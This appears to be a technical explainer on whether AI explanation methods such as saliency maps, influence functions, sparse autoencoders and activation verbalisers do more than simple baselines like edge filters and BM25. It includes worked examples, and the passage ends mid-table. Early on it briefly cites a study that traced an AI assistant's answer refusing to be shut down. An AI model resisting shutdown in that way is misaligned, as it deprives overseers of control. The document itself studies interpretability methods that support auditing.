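# Detecting explanation methods that reduce to simple similarity baselines

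## What it means for an explanation to reduce to a similarity measure

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and returns an account of its behaviour, such as a heatmap over a photograph, a ranking of training documents, a set of features, or a few sentences of text. Engineers use these accounts to find out why a model made a mistake, and auditors use them to look for behaviour that ordinary testing misses. An account is useful only if it depends on the model. Sometimes a simple baseline, a procedure that needs much less computation and uses nothing the model learned, gives much the same result. A method reduces to a baseline when its output carries little or no information about the model beyond what the baseline already gives. Many of these baselines measure some form of similarity, for instance by counting the words that two texts share.

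*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using any model. Some of the pairs looked very much alike. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) ranked training passages by their estimated effect on an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages all shared short strings of text with the exchange, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or no connection to it in meaning. A keyword search might well have found one of them, a passage about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution.

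### Networks, activations and gradients

The models discussed here are neural networks, which use many layers of simple arithmetic steps to turn an input (the pixels of an image, or text in numerical form) into an output, such as a score for each possible label or a probability for each possible next word. The adjustable numbers in these steps are called parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The intermediate results that each layer computes for a particular input are called activations. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each input.

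Training sets the network's parameters. It starts from random values and runs the network on examples. The loss is a single number that measures how far each output is from the desired one. The training program changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds that direction by computing a gradient, which lists how fast one number changes when each of several others changes a little.

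For example, suppose a model with inputs x₁ and x₂ and learned weights w₁ and w₂ computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient of the output with respect to the inputs is (w₁, w₂), because a small increase in x₁ changes the output by w₁ times that increase. This gradient consists entirely of what the model learned. The gradient with respect to the weights is (x₁, x₂), which is just the input. Explanation methods use both kinds of gradient. In real networks, gradients mix the input and the learned weights in complicated ways, so it takes work to find out how much of an explanation comes from the model.

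### Four kinds of explanation

A saliency map gives every pixel or word of an input a score meant to show how much it mattered to the output. The simplest version is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, drawn as a picture. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. For a network F, an input x and a reference input x′, an attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). The reference input is blank or neutral, such as a black image, and represents the absence of whatever the picture contains. The paper calls it a "baseline", which is a different sense of the word from the simple baselines above. The paper's method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies the result by the difference between x and x′.

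Training-data attribution traces a model's output to particular training examples. A prediction depends on the input and the parameters, and the parameters depend on the training data, so an output can be traced to either parts of the input or training examples (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). Ideally, one would delete a document, retrain the model and compare the answers, but this takes far too much computation for a large model. An influence function instead estimates the change from gradients and the curvature of the loss. Its users want to know how the answer would differ if a given document had been left out or added. Grosse and colleagues warn that for neural networks the estimate matches this counterfactual poorly, and that it approximates a more local quantity, close to the model's existing parameters.

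A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, often with tens of thousands of entries. Researchers then collect the texts on which a feature is most active and have a language model write a label for it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope that this method will recover the concepts the original model learned.

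A verbaliser is a language model that turns another model's activations directly into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on a variety of tasks to explain activations, and found that these models matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together, one to describe an activation and the other to rebuild the activation from the description alone. This indirect test is necessary because, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. The descriptions do contain errors. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king of that dynasty who does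 not appear in the text.

A verbaliser should give its user information that can be obtained by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting the model from outside. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) call this privileged information. A verbaliser that only recovers the prompt from the activations gives its user something they already had.

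### Three senses of "reduces to"

The charge that a method "reduces to" something simpler can concern its formula, its output or its usefulness.

A claim that an explanation's formula reduces to a simpler one rests on algebra. Adebayo and colleagues show that on a linear model like the two-weight example, integrated gradients equals the gradient multiplied by the input, so its extra steps add nothing there. Two formulas can also be related more loosely, by applying the same operation to different quantities. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) notes that a basic text-similarity score multiplies two lists of word counts entry by entry and adds up the products. One simple influence score does the same with two lists of gradients, so some researchers call it a similarity measure too.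 Anders and colleagues reserve the word "similarity" for scores that never use the model, which seems better because the question is whether the model makes a difference.

An explanation's output can match a similarity measure's to different degrees, which we can test by comparing their results. Anders and colleagues compared an influence ranking of 100,000 documents with a ranking by BM25, a standard text-search score based on shared words that gives rare words more weight. For one model, the two rankings shared 11% of their top 100 documents. Two unrelated rankings would share about 0.1%, so the overlap is well above chance, but most of the top documents still differ.

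A method's output may look nothing like the baseline's and still be no more useful. Li and colleagues gave a language model only the text of the prompt, with no activations, and on average it answered the test questions at least as well as the verbalisers did.

Suppose a language model names the wrong author for a novel, and a tester wants to find the ten training documents that would correct the answer if the model were retrained without them. An influence method and a word-overlap score each produce ten candidates.

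- Nine of the ten are the same, although the two formulas have nothing in common. The tenth, which only the influence method found, is the source of the mistake. The outputs nearly coincide, yet the method succeeds and the baseline fails.
- The two lists share no document at all, and the error survives retraining without either list. The outputs could hardly differ more, and the method is still no better than the baseline.
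- A mathematician proves that the influence score equals word overlap for some simplified class of models. The language model lies outside that class, its list looks nothing like the keyword list, and removing the documents on it does correct the answer. The proof is right and has little bearing on this model.

If a proof shows that the explanation method and the similarity measure have the same formula for the model under test, the other two kinds of reduction follow, because identical formulas give identical outputs. Such proofs nearly always come with conditions, so whether the other two follow for a real network depends largely on how far it departs from those conditions.

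Whether an explanation is useful depends on what it is used for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists a mismatch between what a method measures and what people claim from it as one of the ways explanations fail. In its example, a researcher uses a simple classifier to detect a concept in a network's activations and reports this as evidence that the network computes the concept. Similarly, a ranking of documents can work well for finding texts on a topic but be useless for finding what caused an answer.

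### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They argue that people can judge only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Mucsányi and colleagues similarly argue that someone who inspects a heatmap by eye compares it with the image and the correct label, and that this comparison does not involve the model. This naturally leads to confirmation bias, in which people approve a map because it marks what they would have looked at. Edge detectors do well under this kind of inspection because they mark the outlines of objects.

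Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and made a heatmap with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Then they replaced all the network's weights with random ones and made the map again. The two maps looked practically identical. A doctor could easily have mistaken the second map for the basis of a diagnosis, even though it came from a random network.

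Testing whether explanations help users does not show whether they reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the marks are unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

Real users may also pay the maps little attention. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a bird-or-dog classifier trained with a tenth of its labels flipped. For the mislabelled pictures, the heatmaps closely resembled those from a model trained with the correct labels, scoring between 0.73 and 0.99 on an index where 1 means identical. Some of that resemblance is expected, since a bird covers the same pixels whatever its label, but it means the heatmaps give little help to someone looking for bad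 labels. Participants in the accompanying study relied overwhelmingly on the model's prediction.

The problem extends beyond images. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects reports that saliency maps, SAEs and even methods that intervene on a network's internals have produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

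### A method's fault or a model's habit

If a model relies on surface similarity, a faithful explanation of it has to resemble the similarity baseline. Testers who reject a method for this resemblance alone may therefore reject a correct explanation.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, documented a reliance on word overlap in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Four models, including BERT, then the state of the art, had done well on the usual test. On these pairs, most of their scores were under 10%, where guessing would give 50%. The training data had encouraged this shortcut, since 2,158 examples supported the rule that a sentence follows if all its words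 appear in the other one, and only 261 contradicted it. A correct saliency map for such a model should highlight the shared words, so it would look much like a word-overlap score.

Later models rely on the shortcut less. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) measures this reliance as the gap in performance between examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and examples where it gives the wrong one, and finds that it shrinks as models get larger and train for longer. Some reliance remains, though. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested recent open models on triples made up of a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that keeps most of the words but changes the meaning. At every layer, there were triples in which the distractor was at least as close to the sentence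 or the paraphrase as those two were to each other, though this became rarer in later layers. These distances between activations do not prove that the models' answers depend on wording. An editing experiment comes closer to showing this. When the researchers edited a fact stored in a model, the change also affected sentences that merely shared words with the edited one.

When Grosse and colleagues applied the same method to a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few words with the exchange but resembled it in theme. The highest-ranked was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. The method can therefore return more than keyword matches, which makes it more likely that the small model's list reflects the model itself rather than a limit of the method. This evidence is only suggestive, because the estimate could also be less accurate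 for one model than for the other.

The same ambiguity applies to SAEs. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on random networks often score about as well on the usual quality measures as SAEs trained on real ones. They allow that the SAEs may be describing something true, because a random network still performs a basic computation, such as passing along the structure of its input. If so, the SAEs work, and the mistake is to take a high score as a sign of learned concepts.

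In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Sundararajan and colleagues' map gave weight to the leaf as well as the insect. The network may well use leaves as a clue to butterflies, or the method may have put weight in the wrong place. They found no empirical test that could separate a fault in the model from a fault in the method, so they relied on axioms that any good method should satisfy. More recent researchers have been less pessimistic about experiments. A tester can change the model while keeping the method and the input fixed, or can train a model to have a known behavior and check whether the explanation reveals it.

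## Choosing the simple baseline a method has to beat

Testing whether an explanation method reduces to something simpler requires a specific simple baseline, and the choice matters because almost any method looks good against a weak enough one. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, checked more than a hundred papers on text search and found that the baselines were often weaker than they should have been. When they compared five neural ranking models with a strong baseline, only one improved on it significantly. Testers should therefore write down the baseline and its settings before they see any results, because afterwards they could too easily pick whichever of a dozen defensible versions gives the answer they hoped for.

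### Leaving out one ingredient

The choice of baseline depends on what information the method is supposed to use. An influence function is supposed to use the model's learned parameters, which enter through the gradients, and a verbaliser is supposed to use activations. The tester builds the strongest baseline that has everything except that information. The baseline for an influence function can therefore use the question, the model's answer and every training document, but not the parameters. If the two perform equally well, the test has detected no contribution from the parameters. If the baseline also lacked the answer, the influence function might do better only because it had the answer.

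Most kinds of explanation need more than one baseline, because they can fail in more than one way.

| Explanation | Simple baseline | What the baseline does without | What a tie suggests about the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Edge filter | The network | It marks outlines |
| Saliency map | The raw input, drawn as a map | The network | It repeats the picture |
| Saliency map | A blob, brightest in the centre | The network and the picture | It marks where subjects usually are |
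| Ranking of training documents | BM25 or TF-IDF | The model | It matches words |
| Ranking of training documents | Embedding similarity | The model under test | It matches topics |
| Ranking of training documents | Size of each document's gradient | The query | It returns much the same list for every query |
| SAE features | Random directions in the activations | The learned dictionary | Any direction would have done |
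| SAE features | Single neurons | The learned dictionary | The dictionary adds nothing to the model's own units |
| SAE features | Detectors for single tokens (words or parts of words) | The model and the dictionary | It responds to particular words |
| Verbaliser | A language model given only the input text | The activations | It infers its description from the prompt |

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a centered blob that is the same for every image can score quite well on tests of how well saliency maps cover the object. The edge filter also serves as a control in experiments that retrain a network without the marked pixels.

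Gradient sizes, random directions and single neurons all come from the trained model, so they are not simple baselines in the strict sense. They are in the table because each leaves out something else that the method needs. For example, an SAE is meant to find meaningful directions among the activations, so random directions are a natural comparison. A stricter control freezes the SAE's dictionary at random values.

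The size of a document's gradient doesn't depend on the question, yet it can dominate an influence score. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched 365 million passages for the sources of factual answers. When they multiplied gradients without rescaling them, long and irrelevant passages often ranked highest because their gradients were large. A passage stating the fact reached the top ten for 1.5% of the questions. This rose to 39.3% after they rescaled every gradient to the same size.

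Some methods may do little more than match answers. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) checked for this with a baseline that scores a training example 1 if it has the same answer as the query and 0 otherwise. The baseline did much worse than the methods they were testing, so those methods were doing more than matching answers.

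### TF-IDF and BM25

The usual baseline for rankings of training documents is a word-overlap score. The simplest one counts how often each query word occurs in a document. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) multiplies each count by a weight that is larger for rarer words, since a match on "Canberra" is better evidence of a shared topic than a match on "city". Its weakness is that a page that uses a word ten times scores ten times as much for that word as a page that uses it once.

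BM25 limits that credit and also allows for the length of the document. It goes back to work by Robertson and Walker (1994), who built simple weighting functions from a word's frequency in the document, its frequency in the query, and the document's length. Anders and colleagues used the version in Lucene, a widely used search library:

score(q, d) = Σₜ c(t, q) · IDF(t) · f(t, d) / [ f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) ]

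IDF(t) = ln[ 1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) ]

- q is the query, d is a document, and the sum runs over the different words t in the query.
- c(t, q) is the number of times t occurs in the query, and f(t, d) is the number of times it occurs in the document.
- N is the number of documents in the collection, and n(t) is the number that contain t. IDF(t) is the rarity weight.
- |d| is the length of the document in words, and L is the average length in the collection.
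- k₁ sets how quickly repetition stops counting. At 0, only the presence of a word matters.
- b sets how strongly length counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25* recommends a k₁ between 1.2 and 2 and a b of 0.75 when neither is tuned. With k₁ at 1.2 and a document of average length, a word that occurs once contributes 0.45 of its rarity weight to the score. Two occurrences contribute 0.63 and ten contribute 0.89, but the total never reaches the full weight. Some versions multiply every score by k₁ + 1, which doesn't change the ranking.

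This limit usually helps. *SPECTRA* (2026) tested search scores on an artificial collection while adding more and more text with the query's vocabulary to unrelated documents. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, BM25 fell from 0.999 with 2% of such text to 0.434 with 36%. Raw word counts did worse than BM25 at both of those levels but better at 24%, with 0.898 against 0.838, because repetition happened to be a good sign of relevance there. Both scores take little compute, so a tester may as well run both.

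### A distractor that outscores the fact

Suppose a language model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", and a tester wants to find the training documents behind the answer. The collection has 1,000 documents of one sentence each. Two of them matter here:

- "The government of Australia sits in Canberra" states the fact in other words.
- "The capital of Western Australia is Perth" is a distractor.

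The tester first discards stopwords, which are very common words such as "the", "of", "is" and "in". This leaves "capital" and "Australia" in the query and four words in each sentence, which is also the average length. If 50 documents contain "capital" and 20 contain "Australia", the rarity weights are:

IDF(capital) = ln(1 + 950.5 / 50.5) = 2.99

IDF(Australia) = ln(1 + 980.5 / 20.5) = 3.89

Every matching word occurs once, so with k₁ at 1.2 each weight is multiplied by 1 / (1 + 1.2), or 0.45. The Perth sentence, a distractor that doesn't contain the answer, matches both words and scores (2.99 + 3.89) / 2.2 = 3.13. The Canberra sentence matches only "Australia" and scores lower, at 3.89 / 2.2 = 1.77.

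Real training text contains similar cases. In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) used BM25 to find training text resembling a test in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. One test sentence was "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy." An exact copy in the training data scored 43.0, and a sentence about someone failing to lift a heavy object scored 36.1. The copy doesn't help because it leaves open who "he" is, while the lower-scoring sentence at least links being heavy with the thing that can't be lifted.

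The result in the Canberra example depends on choices that researchers often leave out of their papers. The table below assumes that five documents contain "Canberra", which gives the word a weight of 5.20. For the row that keeps stopwords, the table also assumes that "the" occurs in 600 documents, "of" in 500 and "is" in 400.

| Setting | Canberra sentence | Perth sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Query without the answer | 1.77 | 3.13 |
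| Query without the answer, stopwords kept | 2.31 | 4.09 |
| Query with the answer | 4.13 | 3.13 |
| Query with the answer, Canberra sentence in a document four times as long | 1.86 | 3.13 |
| The same long document, with b set to 0 | 4.13 | 3.13 |

Adding the answer to the query reverses the ranking. Putting the Canberra sentence in a longer document reverses it again, and switching off the length correction undoes that second reversal.

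Keeping stopwords widens the distractor's lead, because the distractor has the same sentence pattern as the query. Stopwords can also lower a document's score under the original BM25 formula, which lacks the "1 +" inside the logarithm and so gives a negative weight to any word found in more than half of the documents. "The" would have a weight of −0.41 here.

The exact version of the BM25 formula often matters less than how the text is processed. Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, compared eight variants on three collections of news articles and found no significant differences. On one collection, average precision ranged only from 0.252 to 0.257. They note that ordinary settings, such as the list of stopwords, often make a larger difference. *Toward Reproducible Baselines* (2016) cites large differences between four systems that all supposedly used BM25,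 and argues that "we used BM25" tells a reader far too little. These findings are compatible because Kamphuis and colleagues changed only the formula and kept all the text processing fixed. A tester's plan should therefore record how the software splits text into words and which words it drops, as well as k₁ and b.

Boilerplate repeated across documents can distort similarity scores the way stopwords do. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) inspected the nearest neighbours of instruction-tuning documents. Repeated prompt templates often seemed to determine which neighbours BM25 selected. Removing these templates before scoring would probably make BM25 a stronger baseline.

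Long queries also need care, and in data attribution the query is often a whole prompt with its response. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues, 2025) examined a search benchmark with long questions. The benchmark's creators had applied BM25's weighting to the words of the query as well as to the documents, which was easy to miss. Weighting the query raised the average score from 13.7 to 14.8 out of 100, and from 4.3 to 7.9 on one set of programming questions. The gain mostly disappeared on five other benchmark suites, so this setting is worth testing before adopting it.

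### Embedding similarity as a borderline case

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ranking documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's might well rank the Canberra sentence higher, because "capital" and "government sits in" are close in meaning.

It is debatable whether an outside embedding model counts as a simple baseline. It satisfies the definition because it does not use the model under test. But it has learned from a great deal of text, probably including some of the same text, and may have picked up the same associations. An influence function that only ties with it may therefore still reflect its own model correctly, because the two models may have learned similar things. Anders and colleagues leave embeddings out of their comparison, but it seems more useful to include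 them and report them separately from BM25. Beating an outside embedding is good evidence that a method has found something specific to the model, but losing to one is much weaker evidence that the method does not depend on the model.

Outside embeddings rank documents somewhat like word-overlap scores do. Schoenegger and Roth tested how well one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Among pairs of methods that use different kinds of information, only those combining a word-overlap score with an outside embedding exceeded 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

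Embeddings can also come from the model under test. These use what the model learned, so they are a competing explanation method, though not always a strong one. Akyürek and colleagues got their best results from the model's first layer, which suggests that much of the success came from matching words. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that final-layer embeddings performed poorly in every setting they tried.

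### Matching information, tuning and budget

A baseline should be given the same text as the method. An influence function starts from the gradient of the loss on the model's answer, so BM25's query should include that answer too. If the answer is "Canberra" and BM25 is given only the question, the influence function could win merely because its input includes the city's name. *ReQA* (2019) notes a related effect in question answering, where BM25 is hard to beat if the people who wrote the questions already knew the answers.

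The answer in the baseline's query should be the one the method is explaining. Suppose the model had said "Sydney" but the baseline searched for "Canberra". The baseline would find documents that state the truth, and would beat the influence function on any test that counts such documents. That comparison would be unfair, because the influence function was applied to "Sydney" and was never given the correct answer.

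BM25 can also do well because of how the test data is worded. Yu and colleagues taught a model invented functions with unique names, then added distractors phrased exactly like the test questions. BM25 still did well, because the names linked each question to the right documents. Its success is a fair criticism of the gradient methods that missed the link, but it doesn't show how BM25 would do if the documents used other words. Akyürek and colleagues made word matching harder by giving each invented entity four spellings, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and by rephrasing the relations. BM25 then fell behind the other methods. Some of the rephrasing can't have contributed, because BM25 ignores word order and changing "X is the capital of Y" to "the capital of Y is X" keeps the same words. Yu and colleagues argue that BM25's results vary across benchmarks because the benchmarks differ in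 several such ways at once.

The method and the baseline should also be tuned equally. In a test on real facts, Akyürek and colleagues optimised the layers, checkpoints and scaling of their gradient method but left BM25 at its default settings. BM25 still had a mean reciprocal rank (100 divided by the position of the first correct document, averaged over queries) of 77.6, against 62.4 for the best version of the gradient method and 64.3 for the model's own embeddings. The unequal tuning makes this result more convincing, because it favoured the methods that lost. If the gradient method had won, it would have been unclear whether the method or the tuning was responsible. The usual remedy is to choose settings for both on a separate set of queries, trying about as many settings for each.

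Giving each method the same compute budget is harder because the methods need such different amounts of computation. Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 GPUs to compute the influence of 100,000 documents on one response from a model with a billion parameters. BM25 needs no gradients and can search far larger collections. Researchers often save computation by scoring only a shortlist, but this can distort the comparison. Akyürek and colleagues' shortlist contained all the correct documents, BM25's top 100, and 200 others. BM25's score was therefore the same as it would have been on the full collection, while the other methods had fewer incorrect documents to rank below the correct ones. A method that loses to BM25 on such a shortlist would also lose in a full search, but a method that wins on the shortlist might not win in a full search.

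Testing on a shortlist can greatly inflate a method's score. Chang and colleagues found that TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 40.1 on shortlists with about 300 distractors per query, but only 0.1 against all 19.6 million sentences. To compare the scores themselves, the method and the baseline should rank the same documents and return the same number of them. Someone choosing a tool may also want a comparison at equal compute, in which BM25 searches the whole collection while the influence function covers only the sample it can process with that compute.

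## Working out on paper what a saliency map computes

Once a baseline is chosen, the easiest next step is to write down what the explanation method computes. For several kinds of saliency map, a page or two of algebra shows that, at least in simple networks, the map must resemble the input image or its edges. Experiments are then needed to determine how far this holds in real networks.

Researchers designed most of these methods for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. A convolutional layer slides small filters, each a short list of weights, across the picture. At every position, the layer multiplies the pixels under the filter by these weights and adds up the products. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative sums with zero. A unit is active if its sum is positive. The last layer computes one score for each class, such as "tabby cat".

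### Three rules at a ReLU

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the plain gradient map for convolutional networks. They started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. Very close to a given image, a deep network behaves almost like a linear model whose weights are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. Their map shows the absolute value of this gradient at each pixel, using the largest value among the colour channels.

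A program computes the gradient by working backwards from the class score, one layer at a time. DeconvNet (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) and guided backpropagation (Springenberg et al., 2014) make almost the same backward pass but treat ReLUs differently. Let z be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass, and R the value that reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass.

- The gradient passes R on if z is positive.
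- DeconvNet passes R on if R is positive, whatever z was.
- Guided backpropagation passes R on only if both are positive.

In all other cases the method passes on zero.

| z | R | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient maps of real networks look noisy, while guided backpropagation gives clean outlines. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) praised guided backpropagation for producing the sharpest pictures of the features that mattered to a classification. They also compared four networks and found that the more accurate ones had more sharply focused maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) later used guided backpropagation as its example of how altering the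 backward rules leads to failed sanity checks.

### Why guided backpropagation returns the picture

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) worked out what the three rules produce on an untrained network. Their network has an input layer, one convolutional layer with N filters and a ReLU, and a final layer that computes the class scores. All its weights are independent random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. They proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class the user asks about. The gradient and DeconvNet give random noise.

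The proof considers one patch y at a time. Let wᵢ be the weights of filter i, and Vᵢ the final-layer weight that connects this filter, at this position, to the chosen class. Each method's map for the patch is a sum of terms Vᵢwᵢ, and the methods differ only in which terms they keep:

- The gradient keeps the active filters.
- DeconvNet keeps the filters with a positive Vᵢ.
- Guided backpropagation keeps the active filters with a positive Vᵢ.

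A filter is active when wᵢ · y is positive, which means that it points to the same side as the patch. Among many random filters on that side, the parts that point across the patch cancel out and the parts that point along it add up. If c is the standard deviation of the weights and inactive filters count as zero, the average filter is:

c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖

This is a rescaled copy of the patch. Guided backpropagation multiplies it by the average of the Vᵢ after negative values are set to zero, which is also c/√(2π), so the result is still a rescaled patch. For the gradient, the Vᵢ average to zero, so the patch cancels out. DeconvNet keeps only positive Vᵢ, but the patch still cancels out because DeconvNet includes inactive filters, and all the filters together average to zero.

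A small example shows the cancellation. Take a patch of two pixels with values (2, 1), and eight filters of length 1 that point in evenly spaced directions, starting with (1, 0). The network has two copies of each filter, one with a weight of +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", and the other with the reverse. Four of the directions are active: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71).

- Guided backpropagation for "cat" keeps one copy of each active filter, and they add up to (2.41, 1.00), which is close to the patch. For "dog" it keeps the other copies and gets the same result.
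- The gradient keeps both copies with opposite signs, so the total is (0, 0).
- DeconvNet keeps one copy of all eight directions, and these also add up to (0, 0).

With real random weights the cancellation is incomplete, and what remains is the noise in the theorem.

The last step puts the patches back in their places. Dividing by ‖y‖ gives every patch the same length, so Nie and colleagues assume that the patches had equal lengths to begin with. This isn't true of photographs, where some areas are dim and others bright. Without the assumption, their formula gives the picture with its local brightness evened out, which is still recognisable and still the same for every class.

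The number of filters needed grows roughly as p/ε², where p is the number of weights in each filter and ε is the error. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so a few thousand filters at most bring the error below 0.1. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes the whole image as input, so p is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. By the same formula, that layer needs about 15 million units for the same error. Nie and colleagues confirmed the difference by experiment. A random convolutional layer with 256 filters produced a recognisable cat, while a fully connected layer with 4,096 units produced noise. Even when the image was shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, 70,000 fully connected units didn't match the result from 64 small filters.

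### Pooling, depth and trained weights

Many image classifiers also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest output in each small window. On the backward pass, they send R only to the unit that had that output. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the largest one usually comes from an active unit. Max-pooling thus roughly imposes the condition DeconvNet lacked, that z be positive, so DeconvNet starts to return the picture too. The match is imperfect because a window with several active units passes R to only one of them. This may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet's maps. When Nie and colleagues added one max-pooling layer to their random network, DeconvNet's map changed from noise to a visible cat.

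They extended the proof to deeper random networks by showing that the numbers arriving at the first layer still behave like independent Gaussian ones. This step treats activations and backward signals as independent. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, point out that they are no longer independent once the upper layers have made the backward signal more similar to the activations. Under conditions that large random layers nearly satisfy, they prove that a signal resembling a layer's activations produces a closer match to that layer's input than an unrelated signal does. The resemblance can therefore build up from layer to layer.

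Zheng and colleagues also assume less about the weights. The filters have to point in all directions equally often, but needn't be Gaussian. To test this, they filled VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, with three kinds of random weights. Weights drawn from a ring, which point in all directions equally often, reproduced the input about as well as Gaussian ones. Weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, which point along the diagonals more often, did significantly worse and distorted the colours.

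The assumption holds even less well after training, because the learned filters no longer point in all directions. Many first-layer filters learn to detect edges, so a patch without edges produces little activation and drops out of the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches in the same way. Nie and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation on a trained network recovers part of the image, and that the convolutional weights determine which part.

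To explain why the class still makes no difference, they compare two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and find that the histograms of their weights look very similar. This is the weakest step of the argument, because two units can have the same histogram and still have their large weights on entirely different inputs.

The experiments support the conclusion better than the histograms do. Nie and colleagues made maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 images and measured the distance between the maps. It was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods, in both random and trained networks. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, and the other two hardly changed. When they loaded trained weights one layer at a time, guided backpropagation dropped more of the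 background with each convolutional layer, but loading the fully connected layers made almost no difference.

These results cast doubt on what Grün and colleagues inferred from their four networks. The networks differed in architecture as well as accuracy, and Nie and colleagues show that architecture alone can change how clean a map looks. A sharper map is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned better features.

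### How one filter draws an edge

Edges can appear even without the backward ReLU. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter, then a ReLU at every position, and sums the outputs. Each pixel affects only the nine units whose patches contain it. The gradient at that pixel is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to the active units among those nine. This sum doesn't include the pixel values, so for a fixed filter, the gradient depends only on which of the nine units are active.

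The same thing happens on a one-dimensional strip of pixels. Take a filter with weights (2, 1, −2), so that unit i computes:

2xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − 2xᵢ₊₁

Let aᵢ be 1 if unit i is active and 0 if it isn't. Pixel i reaches the output through three units, and its gradient is:

−2aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + 2aᵢ₊₁

The strip has six pixels of brightness 1 followed by six of brightness 5. The table leaves out two pixels at each end.

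| Pixel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit's sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | −7 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
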